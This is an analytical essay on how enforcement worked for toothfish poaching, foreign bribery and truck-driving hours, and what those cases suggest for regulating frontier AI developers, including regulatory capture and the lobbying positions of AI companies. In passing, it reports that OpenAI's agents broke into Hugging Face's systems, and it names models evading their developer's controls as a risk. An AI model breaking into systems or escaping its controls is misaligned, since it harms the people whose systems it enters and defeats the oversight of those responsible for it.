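Patagonian toothfish, which restaurants often sell as Chilean sea bass, lives in deep water around remote sub-Antarctic islands. The international Commission for the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources limits the catch. Companies need a licence to fish, but in the 1990s many ships fished without one. Some were linked to the commission's member countries through their flags, owners or crews. Others sailed under the flags of countries that had never joined, so the commission's rules did not bind all of the unlicensed ships.

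Österblom and Bodin (2012), in *Global Cooperation among Diverse Organizations to Reduce Illegal Fishing*, estimate that the illegal catch peaked in 1997 at about 35,000 tonnes, four times the licensed quota and worth more than $150 million. At the same price, the licensed quota would have been worth about $37 million. The licensed companies could also lose future catches, because the commission would have to cut their quotas if the stock shrank. Its scientists warned in 1997 that toothfish stocks could collapse, and that several albatross species would probably collapse too, because the birds went for the bait on the poachers' hooks.

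In 2003 licensed companies formed the Coalition of Legal Toothfish Operators (COLTO) to get governments to catch poachers and keep illegal fish out of ports and shops. The companies mostly contributed information. Licensed ships reported suspicious vessels, and the coalition helped trace where illegal fish was sold. It also published the names of suspected ships and their owners, and offered rewards of up to $100,000 for information about them.

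Governments found it awkward to name offenders because the commission decides by consensus and some members would have been accusing their own citizens. Companies and environmental groups could publish politically sensitive reports without worrying about diplomacy. Österblom and Bodin write that the commission found these reports useful even when they were controversial.

Governments did the enforcing. Australia, France, Britain and New Zealand searched the ocean with ships, aircraft and satellites. From 2000 the commission also ran a catch-documentation scheme, which requires toothfish shipments to have papers showing that the catch was legitimate before they can enter a member country. The commission also keeps a list of ships caught fishing illegally. Members turn listed ships away from their ports, which makes the ships worth less to their owners.

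The documents mattered because a port inspector who found a cargo without them didn't have to prove where the ship had been fishing. Catching a poacher at sea was slow, and convicting one was harder. In 2003 an Australian patrol ship chased a suspected poaching vessel, the *Viarsa 1*, across the Southern Ocean for three weeks before other countries' ships helped to stop it. An Australian jury acquitted the crew in 2005.

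Over a short period, the licensed industry spent about $2 million (roughly 5% of the value of one year's quota at 1997 prices) on investigating and reducing illegal fishing. Australia spent $270 million, 135 times as much, on armed enforcement at sea. Taxpayers therefore funded most of the enforcement, and the companies benefited from far more of it than they paid for.

They also overcame the free-rider problem fairly easily. Österblom and Bodin describe the licensed industry as small and concentrated, the kind of group Mancur Olson expected to act together. Quotas also help, because a company that holds one can estimate how much of the recovered stock it will get to catch, and newcomers can't simply take that share.

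After the controls were in place, the illegal catch fell by about 90% or more, while licensed catches stayed roughly stable. Österblom and Bodin infer that enforcement caused the fall, not weaker demand for the fish. That is reasonable, though poachers may also have abandoned grounds they had already emptied. The decline wasn't smooth, and *Adapting to Regional Enforcement* (Österblom, Sumaila and colleagues, 2010) counts three peaks of illegal fishing over 15 years. Operators adapted to enforcement, partly by registering their ships in countries with weaker governments.

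COLTO can't take credit for what happened between the 1997 peak in illegal catch and its founding six years later, although some of its members may have been active before then. In a survey of organisations that worked against illegal fishing, respondents rated COLTO the second most important of 117, behind only the commission's secretariat. But only 42 organisations answered, five of them from the fishing industry, and their answers were impressions. The licensed industry also supplied some of the sightings used to estimate illegal catch, so it helped produce the evidence of its own success.

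The companies probably made enforcement faster and better targeted. Nobody can say how many tonnes of fish this saved, but it would have saved very few without patrol ships and the power to refuse a cargo.

### Bribing foreign officials

In the mid-1970s, investigators discovered that hundreds of US companies had made questionable payments, many of them bribes to foreign officials. Congress responded with the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977, which made it a crime for US companies to bribe foreign officials. The chairman of Gulf Oil, one of the companies implicated, testified in support of the bill, while the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the National Association of Manufacturers called it unnecessary and unenforceable, according to Sunlight Foundation's *Influence Abroad* (2016).

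The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act left US firms' foreign competitors free to keep bribing officials abroad. Germany let companies deduct foreign bribes from their taxable income until 1999. These rivals had never accepted an obligation to stop, so the US firms had to get the ban extended to them before they could seek enforcement.

In a 1981 government survey, more than 30% of responding companies said they had lost business abroad because of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act. Companies have a reason to exaggerate such losses, but the economist James Hines found in 1995 that US business activity had fallen in countries where bribery was common.

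US companies complained about the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977, which banned them from bribing foreign officials, and Congress amended it in 1988. The amendment gave companies some new legal defences, which made the duty slightly lighter, and called for negotiations to get other countries to adopt the same rule. Those negotiations, held at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, led to the Anti-Bribery Convention. It was signed at the end of 1997 and now has 46 member countries. The companies' largest loss was probably the contracts they missed out on during the 20 years between the Act and the Convention, but the total is unknown.

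Signing the convention changed little at first. Governments had to pass laws against bribery abroad, but had good reason not to use them against their own leading exporters. To address this, the convention has members review one another and publish the results, and the country under review can't block a critical report. Reviewers first checked whether each country had suitable laws, then whether it applied them. In 2010 they started a third phase that focused on enforcement.

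*Unpacking Compliance and “Leakages” in International Regimes* (Crippa, Malesky and Picci, 2026) reports that member countries pursued 259 bribery cases in 2005–2009 and 641 in 2010–2014. Effective enforcement against most foreign competitors therefore came more than 30 years after the US law.

US prosecutors pursued foreign companies for bribery without waiting for other governments to do so. Brewster (2020) argues that the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention made these prosecutions legitimate, so the US could enforce its Foreign Corrupt Practices Act without putting American companies at a disadvantage. By 2020, foreign companies had received seven of the ten largest penalties under the Act. The German engineering company Siemens, for example, paid US authorities $800 million in 2008. It fell under US jurisdiction because it had listed its shares in New York.

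This seems to have pushed other governments to act. *The Long Arm of the Law* (Kaczmarek and Newman, 2011) compared countries over time and found that those where US prosecutors had intervened were twenty times more likely to enforce their own bribery laws. The ratio doesn't show how common enforcement became, since it could mean a rise from 1% to 20% or from 4% to 80%. US prosecutors may also have picked countries that were already more willing to cooperate. Still, the association is very strong, and a government embarrassed by US intervention has a good reason to prosecute the next case itself.

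#### Where the bribes went

Companies covered by the convention appear to have bribed less. *Nonstate Actors and Compliance with International Agreements* (Jensen and Malesky, 2018) found that after 2010, foreign companies in Vietnam from countries in the convention reduced their bribery relative to competitors from countries outside it. The survey let managers report bribery without exposing themselves. Some managers saw a list of ordinary activities, others saw the same list with bribery added, and each reported only how many items applied. If the averages were 2.0 and 2.2, about 20% of the second group would have paid bribes, but nobody would know which managers they were.

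Part of that gap opened because the outsiders were bribing more. *“Leakage” in international regulatory regimes* (Chapman, Jensen and colleagues, 2021) explains this with a formal model. Suppose four companies are equally ready to bribe for a contract worth $10 million in profit. Each has a 25% chance of winning, so competing is worth $2.5 million before the cost of the bribe. If a new law makes two of them drop out, each of the other two has a 50% chance, worth $5 million, and so has more reason to bribe.

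Chapman and colleagues also found evidence in Vietnam that companies from member countries paid bribes through intermediaries. A company could hire a local subcontractor and let it pay the official. Some companies that seem to comply may therefore be hiding their bribes better.

Vietnam is only one country, and companies from inside and outside the convention compete intensely there, so the findings may not hold elsewhere. Crippa and colleagues tested the idea worldwide with 1,445 alleged cases of cross-border bribery from 2000 to 2019. Case counts can mislead, because a country that prosecutes its own companies vigorously will look more corrupt than one that ignores their bribery. To avoid this, they used only the 658 cases that first came to light outside the company's home country. They then compared companies from countries that had entered the enforcement phase with companies from countries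 that had not, before and after the change.

Where companies bound by the convention hardly competed with outsiders, the bound companies' bribery fell by about 100% of its earlier average, which would mean that recorded cases almost disappeared. Where competition was stronger, the outsiders bribed more. At the highest levels of competition, they added nearly twice as many cases as the bound companies had cut.

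That result applies to an extreme case and concerns the number of bribes, not their size. Its measure of competition comes from trade statistics rather than records of who bid against whom. But it does mean that a rule can work on every company it covers and still make the problem worse in some markets. Duke Center for International Development's *Did OECD Anti-Bribery Convention Increase Bribery?* concludes that such agreements should include as many of the relevant parties as possible from the start.

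The effect on compliant companies is less clear. Crippa's study of foreign investment suggests that regulated companies don't necessarily lose out once countries harmonise their rules.

#### The pause of 2025

In 2025 the US government took the opposite approach and eased enforcement against its own companies. On 10 February President Trump ordered the Justice Department not to open new investigations under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act for 180 days, except in special cases. The White House argued that strict enforcement kept American companies from using practices common among their competitors.

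The order removed some of the pressure on those companies' foreign rivals, even though the rivals' conduct was the reason for the pause. US prosecutors had also been using the Act against foreign companies, as Brewster's figures show. The following month, Britain, France and Switzerland set up a joint anti-corruption taskforce of prosecutors.

The pause ended early, in June 2025, when the Justice Department issued guidelines for bribery cases. Prosecutors were to concentrate on drug cartels, national security and serious misconduct, and to consider whether a bribe had denied identifiable US companies a fair chance to compete. In November a Guatemalan phone company owned by the Millicom group agreed to pay about $118 million to settle a bribery case.

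Congress never repealed the Act, and prosecutors generally have five years to bring a charge, so a company that paid a bribe during the pause could still be charged under the next president. The pause may therefore have changed conduct less than the announcement suggested, but the worldwide data end in 2019, too early to test this.

### Truck drivers' hours

US federal rules have limited the working hours of interstate truck drivers since the 1930s, because tired drivers are more likely to crash. For most of that time, drivers recorded their hours in paper logbooks, which were easy to falsify. Most drivers earn more when they deliver more, so they had a good reason to falsify them.

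Many of the largest trucking companies installed electronic recorders years before they had to. The device connects to the engine and records when the truck is moving, so companies that used it could no longer cheat much on the rules limiting driving hours. They were competing for freight with small firms that still could. The amount of business the large companies lost as a result is hard to estimate, but the cheating was common. In 2017, inspectors found an intentional violation of the hours rules, such as a false log, in 10.6% of their roadside checks on independent owner-operators.

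In 2010 five large trucking companies (Schneider, U.S. Xpress, J.B. Hunt, Knight and Maverick) campaigned for a law requiring recorders in all trucks covered by the hours rules. Four of them ranked among the ten largest in their part of the industry, according to Logistics Management's *Five major U.S. trucking companies endorse EOBRs for all commercial trucks*. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Carrier Alliance Pushing for Congress to Pass EOBR Mandate Next Year* (2010) quotes Maverick's chief executive, Steve Williams, as saying "Time is of the essence". The first bill did not pass that year, and Senator Mark Pryor reintroduced it in March 2011 (Congressional Record, 2011).

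Overdrive's *EOBR, drug clearinghouse bills offered* reported that the main trade associations supported Pryor's bill but the association of independent drivers opposed it. The independents had more to lose, because large companies that already had recorders in their trucks would pay little more under the rule, while a driver with one truck would have to buy a device and give up the extra hours.

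Congress passed a law in 2012 requiring recorders in trucks. According to Levinson's *‘Data Driven’ Review*, the requirement took partial effect in December 2017 and full effect in 2019. Inspectors were lenient until April 2018, then began ordering trucks without a recorder off the road. The government had predicted that the recorders would prevent 1,844 crashes, 562 injuries and 26 deaths a year.

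Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021) tested that prediction in *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring*, using about four million roadside inspections and every crash that met the federal reporting standard between January 2017 and September 2018. They compared small firms, which had mostly waited for the deadline, with eight large companies that had installed recorders long before it. Bad weather or a busy economy should affect both groups, so if only the small firms changed, the new rule is the most likely reason.

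The rule reduced hours violations, as intended. Firms with a single truck had 43% fewer after the deadline, according to University of Arkansas' *New Research Questions Benefits of Federally Mandated Truck Monitoring Devices*. An earlier article by the same three researchers, MH&L News' *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, shows how much compliance depended on enforcement. Among independent owner-operators, the share of inspections that turned up an intentional violation fell from 10.6% to 8.0% under light enforcement, and to 6.0% once enforcement became strict. The share then levelled off, perhaps because inspectors rarely stop any one truck.

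But the same single-truck firms had 26% more violations for unsafe driving, such as speeding or following too closely. Crashes among small firms did not fall relative to the large companies and may have risen. In the unadjusted weekly counts, accidents among independent owner-operators rose 11.6% from 2017 to 2018, while large companies saw no significant change.

Scott and colleagues think drivers were trying to make up for lost time. A driver who used to cover 660 miles in 12 hours, at an average of 55 miles an hour, has to average 60 to cover the same distance within the legal limit of 11 hours. Criminologists call it offence displacement when people who can no longer break one rule start breaking another. It is especially harmful here because earlier research links fatal truck crashes much more strongly to unsafe driving than to fatigue.

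The data cover less than nine months after the deadline, so they would miss any later adjustment by drivers. Freight was also booming in 2018, which could have affected small firms differently from large ones, though the three researchers allowed for shipment volumes and the number of new firms. The evidence that crashes rose is weak, but there is better evidence that they did not fall, which is enough to undermine the government's forecast.

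The large companies mostly got the level playing field they had asked for, although small firms still broke the hours rules more often than large ones. The public probably didn't get the safer roads that enforcement was supposed to bring.

### How frontier AI compares

Four features of these cases help explain why they turned out so differently. The last column of the table applies these features to the duties of frontier AI developers.

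| | Toothfish | Foreign bribery | Truck hours | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could officials see breaches? | Rarely at sea, more easily in port | Rarely | Yes, once trucks had recorders and if an inspector stopped them | Missing reports, yes. Missing tests, sometimes. Poor protection of weights, rarely |
| Could they refuse access to a market or port? | Yes | Seldom, but US prosecutors could fine foreign companies with US links | Yes, inspectors could take a truck off the road | Yes for a hosted model, where the law allows it. No for weights people have downloaded |
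| Did the rule target the harm itself? | Yes, the illegal catch | Yes, the bribe | No, only one cause of crashes | Mostly not |
| Did rivals outside the rule gain? | Some did, by changing flags and ports | Yes, where they competed closely with bound companies | Very little, because the rule covered nearly all trucks | Probably, if they offer similar models |

Of the three cases, toothfish had the best result and best met the conditions, though with so few cases this could be a coincidence. Frontier AI meets some of these conditions for some duties and few for the others.

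The catch document is the most useful idea for AI from the three cases because it made breaches visible without anyone having to watch the ships. A government could similarly require a new model to have an independent evaluator's certificate before a cloud company or public agency may use it. Anyone checking for the certificate could then spot a missing test, whatever the developer said. For this to work, evaluators would have to be hard to fool or bribe.

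Refusing a cargo stops poaching by taking away the profit. The United States, Japan and Europe, which all belong to the commission, consume most of the world's toothfish, so a poacher who lost those markets had few good ones left. A developer that depends on paying customers in the same places is similarly vulnerable if the governments there act together. At present only the EU has clear powers to restrict the sale of a general-purpose model. The threat of losing sales is also much weaker when people can download the model's weights, as in Italy's dispute with DeepSeek.

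AI is uncomfortably similar to trucking in how harm arises. A missing test does not hurt anyone by itself, and a test is useful only if it finds a danger and the developer acts on it. A developer that has to spend three more weeks on tests may try to recover the time elsewhere, perhaps by fixing fewer of the problems the tests reveal or by delaying security work.

The four-firm example shows how this could go wrong. If officials make the rival run its tests, they remove $24 million of expected loss. Suppose the rival then saves money by neglecting to protect its weights, which adds $30 million of expected loss. The industry would be $6 million worse off even though the rival obeyed the rule. The $30 million figure is invented, but officials would not know the real one.

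Scott and colleagues could detect displacement in trucking because thousands of trucks crash every year. There are no comparable statistics for biological attacks that used an AI model. To find displacement there, a regulator would have to inspect the duties that nobody reports on, or count smaller failures such as attempted thefts and models that ignored instructions. The incident reports that some state laws require are a start, and the White House accord's auditors could check several duties at once.

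A company outside the anti-bribery convention could respond by paying more bribes. An AI developer outside a safety rule may gain in a different way. If it already publishes no evidence of testing, as was true of DeepSeek when it released v3.2, it has little left to skip. But it would gain if strict rules delayed other developers' models or made them more likely to refuse requests, and users switched to its own.

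Crippa and colleagues found that this sort of leakage depends on how closely the two groups compete, which is likely to vary among users of AI. A bank in New York may refuse to use a cheap foreign model for reasons unrelated to safety tests, so it won't switch just because American models arrive a month later. A person who wants help with a weapon cares mainly about whether the model will answer. Enforcement at home could therefore drive few customers away from compliant developers, but also do less than expected to stop deliberate misuse. It would still reduce the risk of accidents with the models it covers.

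By almost any measure, the timing is worse for AI, because frontier developers replace their models every few months and enforcement in other industries took years. Catch documents were introduced three years after illegal fishing peaked. The truckers waited seven years from their first bill to the first deadline. US exporters waited 20 years for a treaty, then about 12 more for most of its members to enforce it. Frontier developers do have an advantage the exporters lacked, because California and the EU already have laws in force and firms can ask officials to enforce them.

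A licensed fishing company could also wait for enforcement more safely than a developer can, because its quota entitled it to a share of whatever fish were left. A developer has no guaranteed share of customers, so if a rival takes them during the case, the developer may win enforcement but never recover the sales.

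## When is a call for enforcement an attempt to hurt competitors?

Large trucking companies that already had electronic recorders asked Congress to require them in every truck. An independent driver could reasonably suspect that they did so partly because the requirement would raise small competitors' costs.

Critics also suspect AI developers of trying to hurt competitors when they ask for regulation. But a firm that wants a rule usually expects to benefit from it, so the benefit alone doesn't show that the rule is bad.

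### How a firm can profit from a rule that costs it money

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation, and that it is usually "designed and operated primarily for" their benefit. A government can subsidise an industry, keep new firms out, hold back substitute products or fix prices. A few firms with a lot at stake will organise to get these favours, while millions of customers who each lose a little will not organise to oppose them.

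Stigler tested whether interest groups shape regulation by studying the weight limits that US states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Farmers who owned trucks wanted high limits, while railroads wanted low ones because trucks were taking their freight, mostly on short journeys. Stigler found higher limits in states where more farms had trucks and where railroads carried freight over longer distances, and so had less to fear from trucks. He also found higher limits where the roads were better, so interest groups weren't the only influence.

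Regulatory capture occurs when regulation comes to serve the regulated firms instead of the public. The rules can keep competitors out, but they can also be too weak to constrain the firms they cover.

Bruce Yandle, an economist who worked at the Federal Trade Commission, explained in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) how selfish and principled supporters of a rule can help each other. Baptists supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they disapproved of drinking. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked the same laws because legal shops had to close for the day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the ban, and the bootleggers profited without having to argue for it.

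Steven Salop and David Scheffman, in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), worked out when a firm gains from something that makes its own costs rise too. Suppose a firm sells *Q* units at a price *P* with an average cost of *AC*, so its profit is *Q* × (*P* − *AC*). A new rule raises its competitors' costs, they supply less, and the firm can charge more for the same *Q* units. It comes out ahead if

Δ*P* > Δ*AC*

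where Δ*P* is the rise in the price it can get for its original quantity and Δ*AC* is the rise in its own average cost at that quantity.

Fixed costs can easily meet this condition. Suppose a rule makes every firm spend 5 a year on a safety report. That adds 0.05 a unit for a firm that sells 100 units a year and 0.50 a unit for a firm that sells 10. If the price rises by 0.20 and both keep selling the same amount, the large firm gains 0.15 a unit, or 15 in all, while the small firm loses 0.30 a unit, or 3 in all.

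A fixed cost doesn't raise the price directly, because it doesn't make an additional unit more expensive to produce. If the price stays the same and both firms stay in business, each loses 5. But if the small firm was earning only 4 a year, it now loses money and closes. If the large firm then picks up eight of the small firm's ten sales and earns 1 on each, it gains 8 at a cost of 5. Testing an AI model resembles this example, since the tests cost about the same whether the model has a thousand users or a hundred million.

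Unlike a new burden, enforcement of a duty that both firms have already accepted takes from the violator only what it gained by not complying, such as the $16 million that one firm gained by skipping its tests in the four-firm example. Say the large firm has been paying the 5 all along, and the small firm promised to but didn't. Enforcement adds nothing to the large firm's costs and 0.50 a unit to the small firm's. By Salop and Scheffman's condition, the large firm now gains from any price rise, so someone who looked only at profit would find enforcing a promise more suspicious than inventing a new burden, even though the small firm already owed the 5.

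This defence covers only the duty that the rival accepted. A firm that insists on the strictest reading of a vague promise may be asking for a new rule rather than enforcement of the existing one. A US developer that wants DeepSeek punished for breaking a pledge DeepSeek never signed is also asking for a new rule. And a firm that reports only the competitor taking most of its customers, while ignoring worse offenders, may be right about the breach but still be using the regulator to hurt that competitor.

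### Climate rules and toy tests

Companies sometimes support costly rules because their competitors would pay more. Amanda Kennard argued in *The Enemy of My Enemy* (2020) that a firm may back climate regulation that raises its own costs if the rule burdens its rivals more, since it can then take business from them. For example, an electricity company that burns gas would pay something under a carbon price, but less than a competitor that burns coal. Kennard's evidence from US climate politics fits that account.

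A carbon price is supposed to hurt the heaviest polluters most, though, and the gas company gains an advantage because it pollutes less. Kennard's finding helps explain why firms support a climate rule, but firms would equally support a rule that burdened their rivals for no environmental reason, so their support doesn't show which kind of rule it is.

The toy maker Mattel gained an advantage from the way officials applied a rule. In 2007 it recalled about two million Chinese-made toys because their paint contained too much lead. The US toy industry asked for mandatory testing that autumn, and the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008 required makers of children's products to have them tested by an outside laboratory. But the Act let the Consumer Product Safety Commission approve a manufacturer's own laboratory if this would protect consumers at least as well and the laboratory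 had procedures to shield its results from company pressure. In 2009, the year Mattel agreed to pay a $2.3 million penalty over the lead paint, the commission approved several of the company's laboratories.

Mattel's recalls had helped bring about the law, but Mattel could comply more cheaply than many firms that had recalled nothing. It could spread the cost of its laboratories over an enormous number of toys, while a workshop that made a few hundred wooden trains had to pay somebody else to test them. Small makers protested that the law would put them out of business. After about three years, in 2011, Congress relaxed some of the testing rules for firms with sales of up to $1 million a year, on products they made no more than 7,500 of.

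The Mattel case shows that a sensible general duty, such as testing toys for lead, can favour a large firm through an exception that few people notice. It doesn't show that Mattel wanted the law in order to hurt small toy makers, and Mattel's laboratories may have been better than many independent ones.

### What AI companies have asked for

Anthropic has called for regulation more consistently than its main competitors, though it has often tried to soften particular bills. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required developers of very large models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Anthropic offered to support the bill if legislators dropped a planned state agency and mostly limited the attorney general to suing after a disaster. They made some of the changes, and in August 2024 Dario Amodei wrote to the governor that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs",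 adding that the company was not certain. The governor vetoed it. In September 2025 Anthropic endorsed a successor bill, SB 53, which it said would formalise practices that it and other developers already followed.

Preemption, where a federal law overrides state laws, has been a harder subject for Anthropic. Albergotti (2025), in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill*, reported that the company's lobbying of Congress against a measure to stop states from regulating AI had annoyed the White House. In June 2026 Amodei published an essay alongside a proposed law on testing frontier models, and Anthropic wrote that states should keep full authority to legislate "absent a strong federal law". In October someone leaked a draft bill that the company had been showing to congressional offices.

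The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. If an evaluator found an imminent risk, the department would have to ask a federal judge to suspend the model, and no other federal agency could stop it. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that the draft would also override state and local rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and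 incident reports. Those rules make up most of SB 53 and its equivalents in New York and Illinois.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered critics of the company's draft bill within days. Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced the reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino wrote that the draft left out some things Anthropic wanted, that preemption should be narrow, and that the company would revise the text to give states a clearer role. He pointed out that some members of Congress won't vote for a safety law unless it limits regulation somewhere.

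Six weeks later, on 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for a federal law. The table compares them with Anthropic's practice, using the essay, UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) and the Greek business site Infocom.

| Principle | What the law would require | What Anthropic does already |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assess a model's risks before training it, using it internally or releasing it; report serious incidents publicly | Has begun to assess internal training and use |
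| Testing and auditing | Let agencies or licensed outsiders test models, with power to block dangerous ones | Tests its models, but no outside tester can block a release |
| Embedded evaluators | Give outside experts the kind of access employees have | Has begun working with some |
| Speed limit on AI that improves AI | Wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop later ones | Waits 14 days |
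| Pacing | Allow an agency to stop training or use when a model passes a danger threshold without matching safeguards | Delayed training its next model |

Amodei now wants federal law mainly to set a minimum that states can exceed "in most areas", so it could still override some state laws. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they followed every rule.

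In the same essay he backed three bills that would restrict exports to China. According to The Business Times, they would track Nvidia's AI chips after sale, tighten limits on chipmaking equipment, and ban sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. OpenAI supports all three. The bills would make it harder for a Chinese developer to train competitive models, while placing almost no burden on Anthropic and OpenAI, but they would not make that developer test its models. They may be justified on security grounds, but they don't enforce a shared duty.

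OpenAI has changed its position more than Anthropic has. It opposed SB 1047 in 2024, arguing that Congress should regulate frontier AI, and in March 2025 it asked the White House to override state laws. On 9 September 2026, it called for mandatory national safety rules and endorsed four pending California bills. About two months earlier, its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Malone, in *What the AI Panic Is Actually About*, reads the September call as an opportunistic bid for rules that protect large firms, and quotes the essay's phrase "Use the window." The break-in explains the change equally well, since it made regulation more popular and harder to argue against.

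Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published *People must remain in control of the future* hours after Amodei's essay. It proposes "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people", which would loosen as safety methods improve. A developer would have to show adequate safeguards before its models could cross each threshold. The essay argues that standards should apply evenly, because a company that slows down alone loses ground and can't tell whether others have slowed too. But it doesn't say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the limits, as Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out. OpenAI would measure progress partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of text, though its chief scientist concedes that different labs' scores are hard to compare.

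The other large US developers have mostly resisted binding rules. Google and Meta both criticised SB 1047, and Google also asked for federal preemption in March 2025. That July, Google signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, while Meta refused, saying that it went beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the code's chapter on safety and security. Elon Musk had supported SB 1047, but in December 2025 xAI sued California over a law that makes developers describe their training data. That law is not mainly about catastrophic risk, so he may see no contradiction.

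#### Money for lobbying and elections

Anthropic reported about $3 million of federal lobbying for 2025, while Meta reported about $26 million on all subjects. Anthropic spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026). Some of Anthropic's lobbying is unrelated to safety, including at least $90,000 in California to promote policies that favour data centres.

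Election spending is larger. Leading the Future, a political group that wants a single national AI law instead of separate state laws, said it raised $125 million in 2025. Its main donors include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Brockman, who gave personally. The group has campaigned against Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favour AI safeguards and defends the states' right to regulate. Meta has set up its own political committees.

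Brockman has paid for a campaign against state safety laws and co-written an essay calling for common safety standards. The two are compatible if he wants strong national rules, but the essay doesn't commit OpenAI to supporting any particular law.

### The case against the proposers

Critics begin with embedded evaluators, which Anthropic was quickest to adopt. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) describes them as a standard case of raising rivals' costs, because Anthropic accepts evaluators voluntarily and gains an advantage once governments impose the expense on firms that hadn't chosen it. On this view, Anthropic is both the preacher and the bootlegger in Yandle's story, where one person supports a rule on moral grounds and another profits from it.

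The timing of the developers' calls also suggests a commercial motive. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a September estimate from Mozilla that open-weight models were only a little over four months behind the leading closed American ones. Many of the open-weight models are Chinese, and most cost less to use. Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance at King's College London, calls it "very suspicious timing" for US companies to ask for a slowdown as these models undercut their prices, though she also believes the companies' safety worries are genuine.

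Max von Thun directs the European branch of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies. He warns against letting the companies "form a safety cartel". In his view, firms like OpenAI and Anthropic have many users but little to keep them from leaving, which gives the firms a strong reason to want rules that restrict cheaper alternatives. He prefers the EU's approach to regulation, where public authorities impose testing and security duties. He objects to companies deciding which risks are acceptable and who may compete.

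Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a similar point from the leader's side. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but argues that Anthropic is winning that competition and that a general slowdown suits whoever is in front. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who favours openness, has suggested a rule that would remove this advantage. The laboratory with the best model would agree not to use it to develop more powerful AI, while everyone else could. Howard says Anthropic has "chosen the opposite of the safe path" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Howard doesn't want a slowdown, but he thinks a firm that does should begin by restraining the leader.

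Enforcement may hurt new companies most. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that only rich, established developers could afford the duties Amodei wants. It also questions the evaluators' independence. METR, which investigated the Hugging Face attack, says it takes no money from AI companies, but the magazine reports that some of METR's funding came from Open Philanthropy, the foundation Holden Karnofsky co-founded. Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. The magazine also reports that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years.

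That contract suggests that the burden could fall more heavily on smaller developers. It costs $200 million a year, which is 40% of the revenue of a developer that just reaches SB 53's $500 million threshold, but about 0.25% of what Anthropic raised when it went public. A smaller developer could presumably hire fewer evaluators, but some of the work, such as learning how the company trains and stores its models, wouldn't shrink in proportion to its revenue.

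Defenders of open-weight models also object that some rules that sound neutral would ban open-weight releases while leaving Anthropic's and OpenAI's way of doing business alone. If a law requires developers to keep filters working, or to be able to shut a model down, a developer that has published its weights can't comply. Open-weight models let users adapt them and keep their data private, without depending on a company that may raise its prices or cut them off. An early version of SB 1047 raised this problem in 2024 by requiring developers to be able to shut down their models, but legislators later exempted copies outside the developer's control.

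David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had accused Anthropic in 2025 of pursuing regulatory capture by spreading fear.

#### Critics who think the rules are too weak

Other critics suspect Anthropic of protecting itself from the government. Mowshowitz, who favours much stricter rules, wrote in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* that the October draft offered some transparency and little enforcement in return for overriding important state laws. He concluded that Anthropic's fear of being regulated outweighed its desire for rules that bind every company. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from the summer, mainly because it gave officials almost no power to write further rules and less power to shut a model down in an emergency.

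Anthropic has a particular reason to fear an emergency power that doesn't require a judge's approval. In June 2026 the federal government forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Requiring a judge's approval would have protected it from a repeat. Bullock grants that even someone who cares about safety might want this limit, since a president who disliked an AI company could abuse the power.

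The two sets of critics could each be right about a different clause, though not about the same one. A company could want to require evaluators that small competitors struggle to afford, and also want strict conditions on when anyone can stop its own models.

### Why a self-interested proposal can still be right

A firm's motive for supporting a rule is a reason to check whether the rule itself is justified. In the 1980s DuPont was the world's largest producer of CFCs, chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, and it was better placed than most competitors to sell substitutes. It came out in favour of international limits in 1986. Governments agreed the Montreal Protocol a year later, and the ozone layer is now slowly recovering. DuPont probably expected to gain from the treaty, but the treaty was still a good idea.

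Opponents of a rule have interests too. Amodei and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, have been on opposite sides over China and open-source AI all year, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI*, and Nvidia loses sales when the government restricts exports. Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI start-ups. A financial stake shouldn't be enough to disqualify an argument, because almost everyone legislators could listen to has one.

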